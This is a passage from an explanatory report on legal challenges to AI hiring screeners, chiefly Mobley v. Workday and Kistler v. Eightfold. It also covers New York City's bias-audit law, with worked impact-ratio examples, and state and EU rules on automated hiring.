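The pymetrics records have no independent measure of applicants' quality, and they cover games, not LLM judgements of resumes. A better dataset would follow each applicant across employers and record the job, model, version, instructions, score, cut-off and recruiter's decision for every application. Vendors are the most likely source of such data. The annual workforce reports that large American employers send to the government contain only totals, so nobody can use them to trace one person's rejections.

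Researchers could then compare groups of employers that use the same model with groups that use different ones, for similar jobs and with similar rejection rates. Suppose all three employers rejected 20% of applicants in the groups that share a model, and 12% in the groups that don't. If the applicants were also comparable, the extra 8 percentage points would estimate the effect of sharing a model. Researchers could also study employers that change models, whose rejections should start to overlap less with those of employers that kept the old one.

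Neither comparison would show whether the rejections were mistakes. The blind interviews suggested earlier could, if the sample came from applicants whom the shared model had rejected everywhere. Such data could also help test claims like those in the Workday lawsuit, in which an applicant alleges many rejections through one vendor's software.

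## The Workday lawsuit and the New York bias-audit law

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large American vendor of HR systems, and was rejected every time. His lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is the most prominent American test of whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the disputed tools may not be LLMs. But the judge's reasoning so far would also apply to an LLM that did the same work.

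New York City instead requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools to publish selection rates by race and sex. Few seem to have done so, and the required calculation can't detect unfairness between people in the same group.

### More than 100 rejections

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. His resume lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age.

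He applied to one employer at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on them. He alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, the game-based assessments described in the previous section, and learn from biased data.

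A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

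$$\left(1-\frac{27}{356}\right)^{100}\approx 0.0004,$$

or about 1 in 2,700. That is rare for any one person, but not among millions of applicants. For jobs where only 2% of applications lead to an offer, it rises to 13%.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim, so Lin did not have to decide whether the rejections proved discrimination. She compared Mobley's record to 100 similar, qualified applicants all being rejected by one employer. The comparison is generous to Mobley, since any weakness in his resume would have been in all 100 of his applications.

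### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as when an employer rejects Morehouse graduates because they are Black. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer whose skills-matching software passes far fewer Black applicants may be liable for disparate impact even if nobody intended that result.

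To bring a disparate-impact claim, applicants must identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. In a race or sex case, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have done less harm. In an age case, the employer needs to show only that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

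Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but she ruled that knowledge alone doesn't amount to intent. He may seek to revive the intent claims if he finds evidence for them.

This distinction also affects how useful the experiments in earlier sections might be in court. A test that changes only the name can show that a tool responds to the name, but not that the vendor intended it to. To prove disparate impact, applicants would normally need the actual tool's selection rates, which vendors and employers hold.

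### When software acts as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was none of these because it only sells software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Mobley sued in February 2023 and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it didn't adequately support the claim that Workday fit any of the three categories. He filed a more detailed complaint a month later.

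This time Lin accepted the agent theory. She reasoned that if employers hand a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, to another company, that company can itself be liable. She rejected the employment-agency theory because Workday doesn't find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

The judge tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects every applicant who graduated from a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have no discriminatory intent. If the vendor weren't liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. In her contrasting example, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and rejects those over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its software only carries out the employer's rule.

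The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, filed a brief in April 2024 arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

A vendor that sells an LLM screener would probably be closer to the hypothetical than to the spreadsheet, since the model itself evaluates each applicant. The position is less clear when a small employer pastes resumes into a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot may do the same ranking, but its developer never agreed to screen anyone, and a court might not consider the developer the employer's agent. The employer would still be responsible for its decisions.

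### The age collective

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley's age claim, reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiffs to invite others to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). People take part in a collective action like this only if they opt in, whereas a class action normally covers everyone who fits its definition and often lets members opt out.

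The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Either the employer must have received the result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. Applicants can join without showing that they were qualified, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could matter later, when the court considers damages.

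The order describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". This resembles the text-matching systems in the first section. Workday says the tool uses AI, but neither order identifies an LLM. In July 2025, Lin added applicants screened by HiredScore, another AI product, which Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore used different algorithms.

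News coverage sometimes overstates how many people the AI rejected. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions about 1.1 billion rejected applications and concludes that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Workday supplied the 1.1 billion figure to argue that the collective would be unmanageably large. It counts applications that employers rejected while using Workday's platform, including those no AI feature had scored, and one person can account for many of them. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the collective.

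### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California district court reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. Judge Lin had sided with the applicants on this point in 2024, and the age claim remains in the case. Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order that followed in March changed little and that commentators made too much of it.

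A ruling on June 22, 2026 was more important. The plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and Workday objected that many applicants neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing Judge Lin called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country where applicants lived.

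Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that Lin ruled this was enough of a connection to the state. She added that under California law an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the claim doesn't depend on first finding an employer liable. If this reasoning is upheld, a vendor based in California could be subject to the state's discrimination law for its treatment of applicants anywhere in the country.

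Lin also allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and is a cancer survivor, according to HR Dive. Hughes alleges that screening tools can infer health problems from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them. She did not find that either allegation was false, and the claims on behalf of Black applicants continue.

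### Workday's replies

Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's listed qualifications with those the employer wants, and that they aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. In June 2026, it told HR Dive that customers control their own hiring and that it tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

Even if the first point is true, it doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim, which concerns results. Software can also respond to details associated with a protected trait, as it did in the name experiments, where removing names made little difference to selection rates. Workday's point about customer control is stronger. If recruiters ignored the scores or had switched the feature off, the AI can't have caused the rejections.

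On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that:

- three different features are in dispute (Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch), two companies built them using different data, and each employer configures them separately;
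- for most of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation;
- plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last comparison isn't decisive because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject them, so they will report rejections whether or not the employers used AI. A useful comparison would also include successful applicants and younger ones. Suppose employers using the feature interviewed 6% of applicants over 40 and 10% of younger ones, while similar employers without it interviewed 9% and 10%. The feature would then be a plausible cause of the larger gap. Nobody can calculate these rates directly without applicants' ages, although Lin suggested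 in 2025 that graduation years could help identify older applicants.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she grants Workday's request on the age claim, members of the collective would have to pursue their cases individually. Few would find that worthwhile, because the evidence they need covers thousands of other applicants. Even if she denies it, the plaintiffs must prove that the tools caused a disparity.

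### A consumer-reporting claim against Eightfold

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the vendor whose Match Score outperformed general-purpose LLMs in a comparison by its own employees. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, some of it from outside their applications, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how likely each person is to succeed. The suit does not raise the question of bias.

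They argue that this score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit reports and background checks. If they are right, the employer would have to tell the applicant about the report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer would have to provide a copy and a description of the person's rights. The applicant could then dispute mistakes, and the company that compiled the report would have to investigate.

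Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses information that applicants share or its customers provide, and does not scrape social media. The dispute therefore depends largely on where its data come from and whether it "assembles or evaluates" information for others in the legal sense. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that algorithmic hiring scores can be consumer reports. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute did not change.

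The plaintiffs need to prove only that the law applies and that applicants didn't get the required notices and rights, so they don't need statistics on race or age. The law also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proof of financial loss, which makes large group lawsuits practical. The right to correct a report could help an applicant fix a wrong employment date or a missing degree, but someone who scored poorly because the model penalized their writing style might find no factual error to dispute.

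### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's remaining federal claims depend on disparate-impact law, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC, which had supported Mobley a year earlier, then told its staff to close by the end of September any pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Outside employment, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the housing department proposed removing its own in January 2026.

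In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, which can close it and issue a notice that gives them 90 days to sue.

Applicants lose an investigator that could demand an employer's records at no cost to them. This matters more for automated screening than for most discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only a form letter. Applicants who win disparate-impact claims over race or sex can receive back pay and get the practice changed, but they can't receive the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. Lawyers therefore have little reason to take a single applicant's case, which makes the dispute over group certification in *Mobley* even more important.

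Federal agencies still pursue claims of disparate treatment, including claims of discrimination against White people and men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of majority groups don't face a higher burden of proof. Most newer chat models in the name audits slightly favoured Black names and women's names, so an employer using one could face a claim from a White or male applicant. The applicant would still have to prove intent, and courts have barely begun to consider how that requirement applies to a model's unexplained preference.

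### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation for hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool for a job in the city, an employer or employment agency must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and it must repeat the audit every year. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. These requirements apply even if no one has proved discrimination.

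The duty belongs to the employer, although a vendor often arranges the audit. The duty applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that calls the score one factor among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, even if its recruiters nearly always follow the score.

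The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If group $g$ has selection rate $s_g$, its impact ratio is

$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h},$$

where the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The employer must publish the ratios and underlying rates on its website, with the number of applicants, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool.

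A low ratio doesn't oblige the employer to stop using the tool. The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still be unlawful, and a larger one can be due to chance when there are few applicants.

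Using the median can also make a tool look fairer than it is. In the first section's bell-curve example, the group without the bonus has an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median, which is above four fifths. The ratio falls to 0.70 if the employer shortlists a tenth of applicants, and to 0.59 if it shortlists one in a hundred. An employer could publish the 0.85 ratio while using a much stricter cut-off.

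### A biased screener with a perfect ratio

An audit by race and sex can also miss a large bias that isn't directly related to either. Suppose a screener selects 64% of applicants who use the writing tool it favours and 16% of the others, roughly the rates for sales jobs in the shortlist simulation. The applicants include equal numbers of men and women, and within each sex the tool's users are no better qualified than the others.

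| Men using the tool | Women using the tool | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 44.8% | 35.2% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 30% | 49.6% | 30.4% | 0.61 |

The men's rate in the second row is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 16% = 44.8%, and the women's is 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 16% = 35.2%. The women's rate is just below four fifths of the men's.

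The screener behaves the same way in every row, and applicants who used the favoured tool are four times as likely to be selected as those who didn't. Yet in the first row, the audit shows nothing wrong. Discrimination law probably wouldn't help the rejected applicants much either, because people who write their own resumes aren't a protected group.

In the second row, the audit shows a gap but not its cause. Removing names would not change the gap, though an employer might try it, assuming that the model responds to women's names. With 50 men and 50 women in the pool, the gap could easily be due to chance, and it takes about 200 of each to reach the usual 5% significance level.

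Combining employers' data, which the city allows in some circumstances, can hide problems too. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size, each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. Sellers cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of combined results and still systematically screen people out.

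The law also leaves out age and disability. An employer could therefore comply without publishing anything relevant to the 15,000 people in the Workday age collective.

### Few published audits

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the 95% of employers with no audit report found may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, which is a serious weakness in a law that relies on publicity.

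The city has relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants may not know that a tool screened them. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

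*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty under the New York law as $1,500 per violation, which can accumulate daily. An employer that ignored the law for a year could owe a large sum, but only if the city found out. An employer that expects a poor impact ratio may prefer to risk the fines rather than publish a ratio that plaintiffs' lawyers could use.

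### Rules in other states and the European Union

Several states have gone further than New York City by regulating the results of automated screening or giving applicants more rights. The table shows where each state's law stood in December 2026.

| Place | Status | Main rules for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated decisions, and employers must keep related records for four years |
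| California, privacy rules | Apply to automated decisions from January 1, 2027 | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| Illinois | In force since January 1, 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect, no use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and notice to applicants |
| Colorado | Narrower replacement law due to apply from January 1, 2027 | Notice, an explanation of adverse decisions, and a chance to correct data and request human review |
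| European Union, AI Act | Hiring duties postponed to December 2, 2027 | Risk controls, testing, records, human oversight and notice |

California's civil rights rules also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant when a court considers a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring an annual audit. The privacy rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover an employer whose recruiters make their own real decisions.

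Illinois doesn't require applicants to prove that an employer meant to discriminate through AI, so its law preserves much of what the federal government has stopped enforcing. A broader 2024 Colorado law would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators delayed it and then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

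The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained people to that oversight, keep logs and tell applicants that the system is in use. Applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

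These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports a postponement that took effect in July. Until December 2027, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. Where such decisions are allowed under a contract or with consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.
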